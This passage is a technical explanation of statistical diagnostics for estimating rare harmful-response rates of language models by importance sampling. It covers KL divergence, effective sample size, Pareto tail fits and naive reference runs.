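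Making the proposal fail more often would not fix this. If it gave B with the same 1-in-100,000 probability and A the rest of the time, the scarcity term would almost vanish, but D/r would remain at 81,000. A proposal that gives A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.009 has a hit rate of only 1%, but it produces A and B in the right proportions, so D is zero and the relative standard error is 31%.

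A proposal optimised to produce failures can easily over-represent some kinds and under-represent others. Yang and colleagues train their proposal with a signal that rewards progress towards the event, and they note that training can concentrate on the failures that are easiest to discover. Other kinds then become rarer in the training samples and even harder to find. A signal that also rewards some harmless responses mainly wastes samples, but one that under-rewards some kinds of failure is more damaging, because those failures may get very large weights. They add a penalty for moving too far from the target model, but it cannot recover failures that the signal systematically under-rewards.

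Classical methods have the same weakness, even when the event has a precise mathematical description. A common method, based on the theory of large deviations, shifts the proposal towards the most likely way for the rare event to occur. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where this performs badly because the event can occur in more than one way. In some cases the variance falls more slowly than that of naive sampling, in others it grows as the event becomes rarer, and it can even be infinite. Their alternative estimators explicitly account for the less likely ways that the common method leaves out. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so an unbiased estimate of its failure rate can't have infinite variance, but the variance can still be far too large for any practical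 sample.

### Why long responses are harder

Coverage can be uneven even when the proposal doesn't overlook a distinct answer. The weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences at every token can build up. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, these products can span several orders of magnitude when training on long agent runs, so a few samples dominate the average.

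Suppose every response from the proposal is a hit, and express each weight as a multiple of the average weight. Suppose the logs of the token ratios vary independently and roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The logs must average −0.02 for the ratios to average 1, because a log-ratio of +0.2 raises the weight by more than −0.2 lowers it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, under independence, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared token ratios. Each token contributes a factor of e^0.04, or about 1.04, so a response of L tokens has an average squared weight of e^(0.04L).

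| Tokens | Median weight | Average squared weight | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 640 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 55 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 500 | 0.000045 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The average weight is 1 at every length, but the typical weight falls further below 1 as responses get longer. At 500 tokens, half of the true total comes from responses with weights above 22,000, and only about four samples in a million have weights that large. A run of 1,000 samples will usually contain none, and the median estimate is roughly a sixth of the true rate. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, naive sampling needs 10⁸ samples for a 10% error, and this proposal would need about 500 times as many.

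Real token ratios are unlikely to be independent. If high ratios tend to occur together in the same response, the weights spread out faster than in the table. If the two models disagree mainly on the few tokens that determine whether the response is a refusal, the spread may stop growing early in the response.

The proposal can also be designed to stop the variance of the weight from growing with response length. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proves that this variance increases whenever the two models still differ on later tokens. Angell and colleagues let the steered model write only the start of a response before the target model takes over. The token ratios after the switch are exactly 1, so a 500-token response may have only 20 tokens that affect its weight. However, the target model may return to refusing after the switch, which would lower the hit rate.

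Blending the two models' token probabilities also limits the weights. If the target model's share of the blend is α, the ratio of a token's target probability to its blended probability cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5 and a switch to the target model after ten tokens, a response's weight is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A hit with that weight is still enormous compared with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, so the limit alone does not make an estimate reliable.

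### How many samples are enough?

An evaluator who uses the variance to choose a sample size may draw more samples than necessary. If the target probabilities in the two-path example are swapped, A has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ and B has 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples from the same proposal, 99% of runs give an estimate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is only 10% too low. The relative standard error is still 100%, because the few runs that contain B give estimates about 11 times the true value.

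Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, looked instead for the sample size at which most runs come close to the true value. They became interested through a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count paths across a grid. His estimates fluctuated hugely along the way, but an exact calculation later showed that they were surprisingly accurate.

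Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions R and S, it is

KL(R‖S) = Σ R(y) ln[R(y)/S(y)]

which is the average of the log ratio over samples from R. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If R can produce something that S cannot, it is infinite. The order matters, since KL(R‖S) and KL(S‖R) generally differ.

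For a failure rate, R is the ideal proposal P*, which produces only the target model's failures, in their true proportions, and S is the actual proposal Q. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required sample size is about e^K, where K is KL(P*‖Q), under two conditions. Q must be able to produce every failure, and ln[P*(y)/Q(y)] must be close to its average, K, for most of the target model's failures.

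Their theorem gives a bound on each side of this threshold. With e^(K+t) samples, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√(probability that the log ratio exceeds K + t/2)

With only e^(K−t) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true rate is at most

e^(−t/2) + (probability that the log ratio is at most K − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Both probabilities are for a failure drawn from P*. When t is large compared with the spread of the log ratios, both bounds are small, so an evaluator with far too few samples will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

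We can check the theorem against naive sampling, where the proposal is the target model itself. Then P*(y)/Q(y) is 1/p for every failure, so K = ln(1/p) and the theorem gives a sample size of about 1/p. This agrees with the usual rule that naive sampling needs enough samples for us to expect some failures.

This measure and the variance can give very different sample sizes. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to a sequence of coin flips, where the target coin lands heads with probability r and the proposal's coin is fair. For r = 0.7 and 100 flips, their formulas give about 3,700 samples using the KL divergence and 2.8 million using the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance squares the weights, so rare large ones dominate it, while the KL divergence averages their logs. As a result, e^K is at most 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between P*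 and Q, but it can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

The threshold is a poor guide when the log ratios vary widely. In the two-path example, K is 10.1 and e^K is about 24,000, yet 78% of runs with 24,000 samples contain no B. K is a weighted average of the log ratios, which are 11.4 for B and −1.6 for A, so it describes neither path. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. In a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the estimate converges to the true rate if and only if the ratio P*(y)/Q(y), for a failure y drawn from P*, becomes negligible compared with the number of samples n. For B this ratio is 90,000, so the evaluator needs far more than 90,000 samples.

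The 500-token example also needs many more than e^K samples. Its K is 10, so e^K is about 22,000, but half of the failure probability comes from responses with ratios above that. Covering 97.5% of the failure probability takes about 140 million samples. When the log ratios are this spread out, e^K is better treated as a rough minimum than as a sufficient sample size.

Beh and colleagues also prove that the expected number of hits can grow without limit while the estimate fails to converge. The 500 copies of A in a typical two-path run are a simple illustration. Conversely, a proposal close to P* in this sense must produce failures often, because its hit rate is always at least e^(−K).

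However, a small K doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Beh and colleagues study the probability that a normally distributed quantity crosses a very high threshold, using the best-fitting normal distribution as the proposal. K approaches 0.42 as the event becomes rarer, so the sample size needed for convergence no longer grows with 1/p. But because the weights have such heavy tails, Beh and colleagues conjecture that naive sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples to work.

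If the divergence can be calculated, an evaluator can draw more samples or choose a proposal closer to the target, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes. For language models, this calculation is difficult because K is an average over the target model's own failures, and the evaluator is using importance sampling because those failures are too rare to collect. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their theory may not be very useful in practice for this reason.

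### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence in the theorem has two parts, much like the variance. Write Q_hit for the distribution of the proposal's hits. Then

KL(P*‖Q) = ln(1/r) + KL(P*‖Q_hit)

The term ln(1/r) measures how rare hits are, and KL(P*‖Q_hit) measures how poorly those hits cover the target model's failures. In the two-path example, the first term is 0.7 and the second is 9.4.

The forward KL divergence, KL(P*‖Q_hit), averages over the target model's failures, so it is large when the proposal seldom produces some of them. The reverse KL divergence, KL(Q_hit‖P*), averages over the proposal's hits, so it is large when many of them are failures that the target model would almost never produce. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the forward divergence to measure coverage and the reverse to measure realism.

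Poor coverage harms a failure-rate estimate far more than poor realism does. In contrast to the two-path proposal, another proposal might give A with probability 0.05, B with probability 0.45, and a bizarre harmful answer C with probability 0.5. The target model gives C with probability 10⁻¹², so C has a negligible effect on p.

| Proposal | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Typical estimate from 1,000 samples |
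|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never gives B | 9.4 | 2.3 | A tenth of the true rate |
| Gives C half the time | 0.7 | 7.4 | Within about 3% of the true rate |

The copies of C have almost no weight, so they waste half the samples but do not distort the estimate. The proposal with the lower reverse KL gives the much worse result.

Reverse KL is easier to measure because it is an average over samples the evaluator already has. In a toy example, Yang and colleagues found that small batches gave estimates of reverse KL close to the true value, while most batches severely underestimated the chi-squared divergence. This is one reason they use a reverse KL divergence in their training penalty. But calculating KL(Q_hit‖P*) also requires the true failure rate, since P*(y) is P(y)/p for a failure. If the evaluator uses the estimate of 10⁻⁶ from a run without B, the calculated reverse KL is zero instead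 of 2.3, and the proposal appears perfect.

Directly measuring forward KL requires examples of the target model's failures. Xun and colleagues collected these examples by drawing 50 million responses per prompt from a small model. They still capped the log ratio for each response at 50, because one failure that the proposal could not produce would make the average infinite.

Angell and colleagues try to select the proposal with the lowest forward KL, but they compare the candidates using a sample of weighted hits from those same candidates. If no candidate produces B in that sample, B doesn't affect the comparison, and they may select a proposal that almost never produces B.

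## What do weight variance and effective sample size show, and what do they miss?

Evaluators can rarely measure how well a proposal covers the target model's failures, so they usually judge a run by its weights. The most common summary is the effective sample size (ESS), which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Evaluators read effective sample size (ESS) as a number of equally weighted samples. A low ESS is often a useful warning. A high ESS is harder to interpret, because a proposal that misses most of the failures can score as well as a good one.

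### Where the formula comes from

Suppose an analyst averages n independent measurements x₁, …, xₙ, each with variance σ², using fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ. The weighted mean Σwᵢxᵢ/Σwᵢ has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted mean of m such measurements has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is the effective sample size (ESS).

The same number can be written in terms of how much the weights vary. Let CV be the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The sum of the weights is n times the mean, and the sum of their squares is n times the squared mean times (1 + CV²). Dividing gives

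ESS = n / (1 + CV²)

The ESS ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to n, when all the weights are equal and CV is 0. For example, if five samples have weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the weights sum to 8 and their squares sum to 20, so the ESS is 8²/20, or 3.2.

Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, give another interpretation of the ESS. If we repeatedly draw pairs of samples, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, the ESS is the average number of pairs we need to get one in which both draws pick the same sample.

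The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the factor 1 + CV² in *Survey Sampling* (1965) to describe how much precision a survey loses when some respondents are weighted more heavily than others. His derivation applies when the weights are unrelated to the answers. In importance sampling, the weights and verdicts are closely related, because a good proposal gives failures small weights and refusals large ones.

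Augustine Kong brought the formula to importance sampling in *A Note on Importance Sampling Using Standardized Weights* (1992). He compared the variance of a self-normalised estimate with that of naive sampling, and approximated the ratio of the two by 1 + CV². The approximation does not depend on the quantity being estimated. For a failure rate, this matters a great deal. With w_hit for the average weight of the target model's hits and w_safe for the average weight of its other responses, the large-sample ratio is

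true ratio = (1 − p) w_hit + p w_safe

and Kong's approximation is

1 + CV² = p w_hit + (1 − p) w_safe

The two coefficients have changed places. When failures are rare, the approximation depends almost entirely on the weights of the safe responses.

In the three-answer example, where p is 10⁻⁴ and the proposal fails 20% of the time, w_hit is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and w_safe is 1.25. The true variance ratio is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, so 500 weighted samples are as informative as 800,000 naive ones, but the ESS formula gives 400.

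The formula could never give 800,000, because its maximum is n. Martino and Elvira point out that the true variance ratio has no such limit, and that a proposal close to the ideal one can outperform naive sampling. Evaluators generally can't compute the true ratio, so they need an approximation. Martino and Elvira say formulas like this one are popular because they also measure how evenly the weight is spread across the samples. Elvira, Martino and Robert had earlier examined the formula's assumptions in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2022).

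### All samples or only hits

An evaluator can compute the ESS from every sample or from the hits alone, and the two results can be very different. The table shows typical values of both for 500 samples in the three-answer example, along with the relative standard error of the plain estimate.

| Proposal | ESS over all samples | ESS over hits | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 500 | Usually 0 | 447% |
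| 20% hits, A and B in proportion | 400 | 100 | 9% |
| 20% hits, nearly all of them A | 400 | 28 | 18% |
| 99% hits, A and B in proportion | 5 | 495 | 0.5% |

The ESS over all samples ranks these proposals almost backwards. It is highest for the target model itself, which usually produces no hits, and lowest for the proposal that gives by far the best estimate. It also doesn't change when the proposal neglects answer B. This ESS measures how closely the proposal's responses as a whole resemble the target model's, and a proposal built to find failures has to differ from the target model.

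The ESS over all samples is more relevant to a self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of all the weights. That sum is unstable under the 99% proposal, which produces only about five refusals in 500 samples. Even for this estimate, the ESS describes the denominator and not the failure rate.

The ESS over hits does track the error of the plain estimate. Estimating the variance from the sample in the usual way, and dividing by the squared estimate, gives

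(estimated relative standard error)² = 1/(ESS over hits) − 1/n

With 100 effective hits out of 500 samples, the squared relative standard error is 1/100 − 1/500 = 0.008, so the relative standard error is about 9%. An effective sample size (ESS) computed over hits therefore restates the usual error bar as a number of hits. It is useful for seeing how many hits the estimate effectively depends on, but it can't reveal a problem that the error bar misses.

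Yang and colleagues use both versions while training a proposal. They divide the ESS over all samples by the number of samples, and the ESS over hits by the number of hits, which gives two ratios between 0 and 1. With unlimited samples, the ratio for hits would equal 1/(1 + D), where D is the chi-squared divergence that measures poor coverage. The training program penalizes the proposal for departing from the target model. It strengthens the penalty when the ratio is below a set value and weakens it when the ratio is above that value. It uses the ratio for all samples until 10% of the samples are hits, then switches to the ratio for hits.

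The targets are low, at 0.005 for all samples and 0.1 for hits. However bad the proposal is, the ESS is at least 1, the value it takes when a single sample carries all the weight. In a batch of 128 samples, the ratio for all samples therefore can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.008. This is above the 0.005 target, so early in training the rule can only weaken the penalty.

### Alternatives based on entropy

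Martino and Elvira show that most of the alternatives to the usual formula belong to a single family, which Huggins and Roy had proposed earlier. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and call the rescaled weights vᵢ. The family is

ESS = (Σ vᵢ^β)^(1/(1 − β))

where β is a number the analyst chooses. Setting β to 2 gives the usual formula. As β approaches 1, the result approaches the perplexity, which is the exponential of the entropy −Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ. As β grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest rescaled weight. Setting β to 0 simply counts the samples with non-zero weight.

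For the five weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, setting β to 0 gives an ESS of 5, the perplexity gives 4, the usual formula gives 3.2, and the largest-weight version gives 2. In two simulated scenarios, Martino and Elvira found that values of β above 2 came closest to the true variance ratio. Since a higher β gives a lower ESS, the usual formula overstated the ESS in those scenarios.

The choice of β changes how severely the formula penalises large weights in the sample, but no choice of β accounts for large weights that the sample missed. Ecologists use the same family of formulas, called Hill numbers, to express a habitat's diversity as a number of equally common species. A Hill number computed from a net of fish describes only the species in the net, whichever β the ecologist picks.

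These formulas also use only the samples' weights. Martino and Elvira note that two samples with similar weights may be nearly identical or very far apart, and that samples far apart are often more informative. They warn that all the weights can be equal even in a disastrous run, for instance when the samples are very close together or all lie in a flat part of the target distribution's tail.

### A perfect score for a bad run

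In the two-path example, the target model usually fails through answer B, but 99% of runs of 1,000 samples contain no B. In those runs, the roughly 500 copies of answer A all have the same weight, so the ESS over hits is about 500, the maximum possible, even though the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. If one B appears, its weight of 0.9 is about 900 times the combined weight of the As, and the ESS over hits drops to 1.0. The ESS over all samples is about 500 with or without a B, because refusals have a weight of about 2 and a single B hardly affects it.

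With D at about 40,500, the 500 hits have a true effective sample size (ESS) of only about 0.01. The next table keeps the same target model, in which B accounts for 90% of failures, and varies how often B appears among the proposal's hits. The true ESS is 500/(1 + D), and the last column shows the ESS an evaluator would compute from a typical run with 500 hits.

| B's share of the proposal's hits | Runs with no B | True ESS over hits | ESS over hits in a typical run |
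|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 10% | 0% | 62 | 62 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.6 | 500 |
| 0.002% | 99% | 0.01 | 500 |

As coverage gets worse, the computed ESS at first falls, as it should. Once B becomes so rare that most runs miss it, the computed ESS returns to a perfect score, so an ESS of 500 may come from the best proposal in the table or the worst. An ESS of 6 here comes from a run that has found both kinds of failure, and its estimate is probably within a factor of two of the truth.

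Most batches in Yang and colleagues' toy example also severely underestimated D. The proposal concentrated on one side of the failure region, and most batches contained no responses from the other side. D was underestimated because a neglected response adds to it in proportion to the response's squared weight, so the responses that add most to D are those the proposal is least likely to draw. Yang and colleagues conclude that an estimate of D can be least reliable where coverage is worst. They use the ESS as rough feedback during training and don't accept a high value as proof of good coverage.

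### The highest ESS and the most zeros

Liu and colleagues report a case in which the method with the highest ESS almost never finds the event. They had TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continue the opening of a story for 20 tokens. A continuation counted as a hit if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. About a million naive samples gave a hit rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

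Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates text from the target model but pauses several times to sort the unfinished responses into groups, copying some responses and dropping others. It can group them by the classifier's score or by the model's internal activations. As a control, Liu and colleagues also grouped responses at random. They compared these versions with Angell and colleagues' steering method.

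| Method | ESS | Runs that returned zero | Standard deviation across runs, divided by their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal | 747 | 10.9% | 2.2 |
| Grouping by classifier score | 751 | 5.9% | 2.6 |
| Grouping by activations, then score | 752 | 2.9% | 1.6 |
| Random grouping | 4,085 | 91.2% | 3.3 |

The paper marks a higher ESS as better. Random grouping has more than five times the ESS of any other method, although about nine in ten of its runs found nothing. (The paper's figure of 91.2% fits 31 of 34 runs, not the 40 it states.) Naive sampling would have an even higher ESS, because its weights are all equal and each run's budget of 14,336 samples would give an ESS of 14,336. At a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, about 84% of such runs would contain no hit.

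The figure of 4,085 also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which defines the ESS over hits only and sets it to zero when a run has none. Random grouping, the control, had a hit rate of 0.1%, or about 14 hits per run, so its ESS can't be above about 14. The discrepancy also appears outside the control. On another story opening, one of the activation-based versions had an ESS of 704 with only about 370 hits per run.

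These figures most likely count all samples rather than only hits. The ESS for random grouping is 4,085 on all four story openings, even though the share of runs returning zero varies from 72.5% to 95%. Under random grouping, the weights depend on the random numbers used to form the groups and not on the text. If the runs used the same random seeds, the ESS over all samples would be the same for every opening, while the ESS over hits would vary.

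A second set of results in the same paper does fit the stated definition. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, each run drew 256 samples from the steered proposal. On one request, 0.391% of the samples were hits, or one per run, and the reported ESS is 1.00. On another, 2.34% were hits, or six per run, and the ESS is 5.92. The 5.92 and the 747 are not comparable because they measure different quantities.

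The ESS also doesn't predict which of the other methods is most consistent. The first three rows of the table have almost the same ESS, but their relative spread across runs ranges from 1.6 to 2.6. If the steered proposal's ESS of 747 were a count of independent hits, the error per run would be less than 4%, but the actual spread is more than 200%. The ESS formula also treats every sample as independent, even though in the grouping methods, responses copied from the same unfinished text are related to one another.

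### The largest weight

A simple check is to divide the largest weight among the hits by the total weight of the hits. Deleting that response would lower the estimate by this share, m. The ESS over hits lies between 1/m and 1/m², so a share of 50% means an ESS of at most 4 and an error bar of nearly 50% or more.

The evaluator then has to read that response, because a false alarm would have the same share of the estimate as a real failure that the proposal rarely produces. In the two-path example, when B occasionally appears, it accounts for 99.9% of the estimate. The evaluator should keep B and build a proposal that produces it more often.

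Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a diagnostic based on the same share. They first proved that a small estimated variance is a poor sign of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below it, and that sample size doesn't depend on the target or the proposal. An evaluator who stops when the estimated variance is small may therefore stop long before the estimate has converged.

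Their alternative is to average the largest weight's share over many repeated runs and accept the sample size once this average is close to zero. For the hits in the two-path example, the exact average at 1,000 samples is about 1.2%, nearly all of it from the 1% of runs that contain B. An evaluator who repeats the run 100 times has a 37% chance of never drawing B, and would then compute an average of 0.2%. With a cut-off of 1%, the evaluator would therefore often accept this sample size, even though the exact average is above the cut-off.

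### The Pareto tail index

The weights already sampled can sometimes show that larger ones are likely. If they span several orders of magnitude, further sampling will probably produce larger weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights (about the top 95 in a sample of 1,000). The fitted shape parameter, k̂ ("k-hat"), describes how slowly the tail falls away.

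For a true Pareto tail, the variance is finite only when k is below 0.5, and the mean only when k is below 1. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues regard estimates as unreliable when k̂ is above 0.7. For fewer than about 2,200 samples, they use a stricter limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.67 for 1,000 samples and 0.5 for 100. If a language model's output length is limited, the sample weights can't have infinite variance, but a high k̂ still indicates that the sample is too small for the average to have settled.

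This works well for the weights of long responses. In the earlier example where small differences accumulate at every token, k̂ from 1,000 samples would be roughly 0.5 for 50-token responses, 0.8 for 100 tokens and 2 for 500 tokens. It would correctly pass the shortest length and reject the two longer ones, which need far more samples.

The fit extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it can only account for larger weights that continue the same trend. In a typical two-path run, all the hits have the same weight, so there is no tail to fit. B's weight is 450,000 times larger, and no weights fall in between. A steered model that refuses to produce one whole category of harmful answer could leave a similar gap.

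For a failure rate, the evaluator should fit the tail to the weights of only the samples that failed. A fit to all the weights would mostly describe refusals, as the ESS over all samples does.

### The average weight

The average weight should be close to 1, because P(y)/Q(y) has an expected value of 1 under any proposal that can produce every response the target model can. In the three-answer example, the average of 500 weights has a standard error of 0.022, so it should fall between about 0.96 and 1.04 in 95% of runs.

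This check is best at finding software errors. For example, if the program reports the wrong probabilities after top-p sampling, the average weight of 100-token responses can rise more than a hundredfold. With correct probabilities, Markov's inequality implies that fewer than 5% of runs can have an average weight above 20, however badly the proposal covers the target model. A very high average is therefore strong evidence of a mistake.

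A low average weight can mean that truncation has removed responses from the proposal, but the ideal proposal also has a low average weight, equal to p, and its plain estimate is exactly right. Any proposal that almost never refuses will have a low average weight in most runs for the same reason.

An average weight near 1 provides almost no evidence about the failure rate. Failing responses contribute only p to the expected average, and safe responses contribute the rest. In the two-path example, missing B lowers the average by 9 × 10⁻⁶, while random variation with 1,000 samples is about 0.03. An error that affects only failing responses, such as a difference between two programs in how they score unusual text, would be just as hard to detect from the average.

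### Repeating the run

Repeated runs with different random seeds test whether the error bars are realistic. If each run has an estimated error of 4% but the estimates differ by a factor of three, the error bars are too small. The evaluator should retrain or retune the proposal for some of the repeats, since two training runs may produce proposals that concentrate on different kinds of failure. Repeats that reuse one proposal tend to miss the same failures. In the two-path example, five such repeats would usually agree on an estimate that is ten times too low.

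How an evaluator summarises the repeats also matters. Yang and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 Small, an early language model, would produce rare tokens. Their estimates for the token "TheNitrome" were the most widely scattered and were systematically too low. Yet this token showed the greatest improvement over naive sampling when judged by relative mean squared error, the usual measure based on variance.

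This measure barely penalises underestimates. If the true failure rate were 10⁻¹⁰, a method that always returned zero would appear 10 million times better than naive sampling with 1,000 samples.

### Why passing every check is not enough

An average weight far above 1 suggests that the probabilities are wrong, so the evaluator should discard the results and fix the software. The estimate is too imprecise to report yet if the ESS over hits is below about 10, a single hit supplies most of the estimate, k̂ is above its limit, or repeats disagree by more than their error bars. The evaluator should then keep the samples and collect more, preferably from a better proposal.

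Discarding such a run and trying again would bias the estimate. In the two-path example, the runs with a low ESS over hits are the ones that contain B. If the evaluator rejected every run with fewer than 10 effective hits, the remaining estimates would average 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true rate, no matter how many runs there were.

An estimate can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose two evaluators use the target model and proposal from the two-path example, but only the first counts answer B as a failure. The true failure rate is then 10⁻⁵ for the first evaluator and 10⁻⁶ for the second. In 99% of runs, B doesn't appear, so both evaluators have the same responses, weights and verdicts. Both estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low for the first evaluator and correct for the second. Any check computed from those samples must give both evaluators the same result.

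The evaluator can't rule out a large contribution from B without information from outside the sample, such as a limit on how large a weight can be. Blending the target model's token probabilities into the proposal provides such a limit. If no weight can exceed M, and a kind of failure that the evaluator named in advance never appears in n samples, then with 95% confidence its probability is below about 3/n under the proposal and therefore below about 3M/n under the target model. With the earlier limit of 1,024 and a run of 1,000 samples, this bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing. A smaller M would lower the bound, but never below 3/n, because the weights average 1 and M therefore can't be less than 1. The evaluator could have obtained a bound of 3/n from n naive samples with no such failure.

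## What can an unbiased reference run detect, and how large must it be?

The simplest reference run is a set of naive samples scored by the same judge. It provides information from outside the weighted sample because the proposal doesn't influence which failures appear in it. In the two-path example, answer B accounts for nine in ten naive hits on average, although the proposal almost never produces it. The typical reweighted estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies about one hit in a million naive samples, but the true rate is 10⁻⁵, so a run of that size would contain about ten.

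A reference run can also expose errors from clipping, truncation of the proposal and mismatched probabilities, because its estimate uses no weights. It is much less useful for detecting judge error, since a judge that misses a kind of failure will miss it in both runs. False alarms on ordinary responses appear mostly in the reference run, so an evaluator who finds more hits there than expected should read them before concluding that the proposal is at fault.

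### How precise is a count of hits?

The standard exact interval for a hit rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k hits in n samples, its 95% limits are the rates p_low and p_high that satisfy

probability(k or more hits, if the rate is p_low) = 0.025

probability(k or fewer hits, if the rate is p_high) = 0.025

where the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. Whatever the true rate, the interval contains it in at least 95% of runs.

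Ten hits in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 10⁻³ and an interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote but print the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The exponent appears to be a misprint, because that value is below their lower limit.

When failures are rare, the width of the interval relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of hits, k. The relative standard error is about 1/√k.

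| Hits | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |
| 500 | 4.5% | 0.91 to 1.1 |

With no hits, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher than the earlier bound of 3/n because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

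Angell and colleagues compare their reweighted estimates with 10,000 naive samples per request. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one hit on average, and the interval for one hit extends from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. A reweighted estimate anywhere in that range would agree with the reference.

### How many samples does the check need?

Catching a large error takes far fewer samples than measuring the rate. Suppose the reweighted estimate is p̂ and the evaluator draws 1/p̂ naive samples. If the estimate is accurate, the expected number of hits is 1. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number is 10. The evaluator can decide in advance to reject the estimate if there are four or more hits. For rare events the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so

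probability(4 or more hits, if 1 is expected) = 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9%

probability(4 or more hits, if 10 are expected) = 1 − e⁻¹⁰(1 + 10 + 50 + 167) ≈ 99%

The check therefore rejects an accurate estimate about 2% of the time and detects a tenfold underestimate 99% of the time. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 100/p̂ samples. For an estimate of 10⁻⁹, the check takes a billion samples and the measurement takes 100 billion.

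Smaller errors need larger runs:

| Underestimate to catch | Naive samples | Reject at | Accurate estimates rejected | Underestimates caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.1/p̂ | 2 hits | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Tenfold | 1/p̂ | 4 hits | 1.9% | 99% |
| Threefold | 8/p̂ | 15 hits | 1.7% | 98% |
| Twofold | 25/p̂ | 36 hits | 2.2% | 98% |

A run of 1/p̂ samples would catch a threefold underestimate only 35% of the time, and it is nearly useless against overestimates because zero hits is a common result even when the estimate is accurate. An evaluator can catch a tenfold overestimate by drawing about 8/p̂ samples and rejecting the estimate if there are two hits or fewer.

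These figures are correct only if p̂ is exact. If random variation has made p̂ 30% too low, the tenfold check rejects it about 6% of the time.

An evaluator who uses an unbiased reference run to check every estimate for tenfold errors needs at least a hundredth of the samples that naive sampling would need for 10% precision. Reweighting can therefore reduce the total number of samples by a factor of 100 at most, however good the proposal is.

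Checking many prompts together takes fewer samples per prompt than checking each one separately. Suppose the reweighted estimate is 10⁻⁵ for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, and the evaluator draws 10,000 naive samples per request. If the estimates are correct, the expected number of hits is 0.1 per request and about 31 in total. If every estimate is half the true rate, the expected total is about 63, more than five standard deviations higher. This works only for errors that many prompts share, because a tenfold underestimate on one request would add less than one hit to the expected total.

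If the evaluator checked all 313 requests separately, with enough samples for each, the four-hit rule would reject about six of them even if every estimate were accurate. The evaluator could rerun the rejected requests with new naive samples to see which discrepancies persist.

### Scoring the reference hits under the proposal

Hits in the reference run represent the target model's failures in their true proportions, so the evaluator can learn more from each hit by computing how likely the proposal was to produce it.

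In the two-path example, every hit in a typical weighted run is an A failure with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas a B failure found by naive sampling has a weight of 0.9. One B failure is enough to show that the proposal neglects a kind of failure. A run of about 330,000 naive samples has a 95% chance of containing one, and is a third as long as the run needed for the four-hit rule.

For longer responses, weights vary even under a fairly good proposal, so the evaluator needs a standard for when a weight is too large. One standard is Beh and colleagues' condition for convergence, which is that P*(y)/Q(y) should be far below the number of weighted samples. Dividing a naive hit's weight by the naive estimate of the failure rate approximates this ratio, and B fails the test by a wide margin.

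If none of k naive hits has an unusually large weight, the evaluator can be 95% confident that neglected failures make up less than 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of the total failure probability. That limit is 95% for one hit, 26% for ten and 1.2% for 250. To measure coverage, Xun and colleagues hold out 250 naive hits per task from a corpus of a billion responses.

### How a reference can mislead

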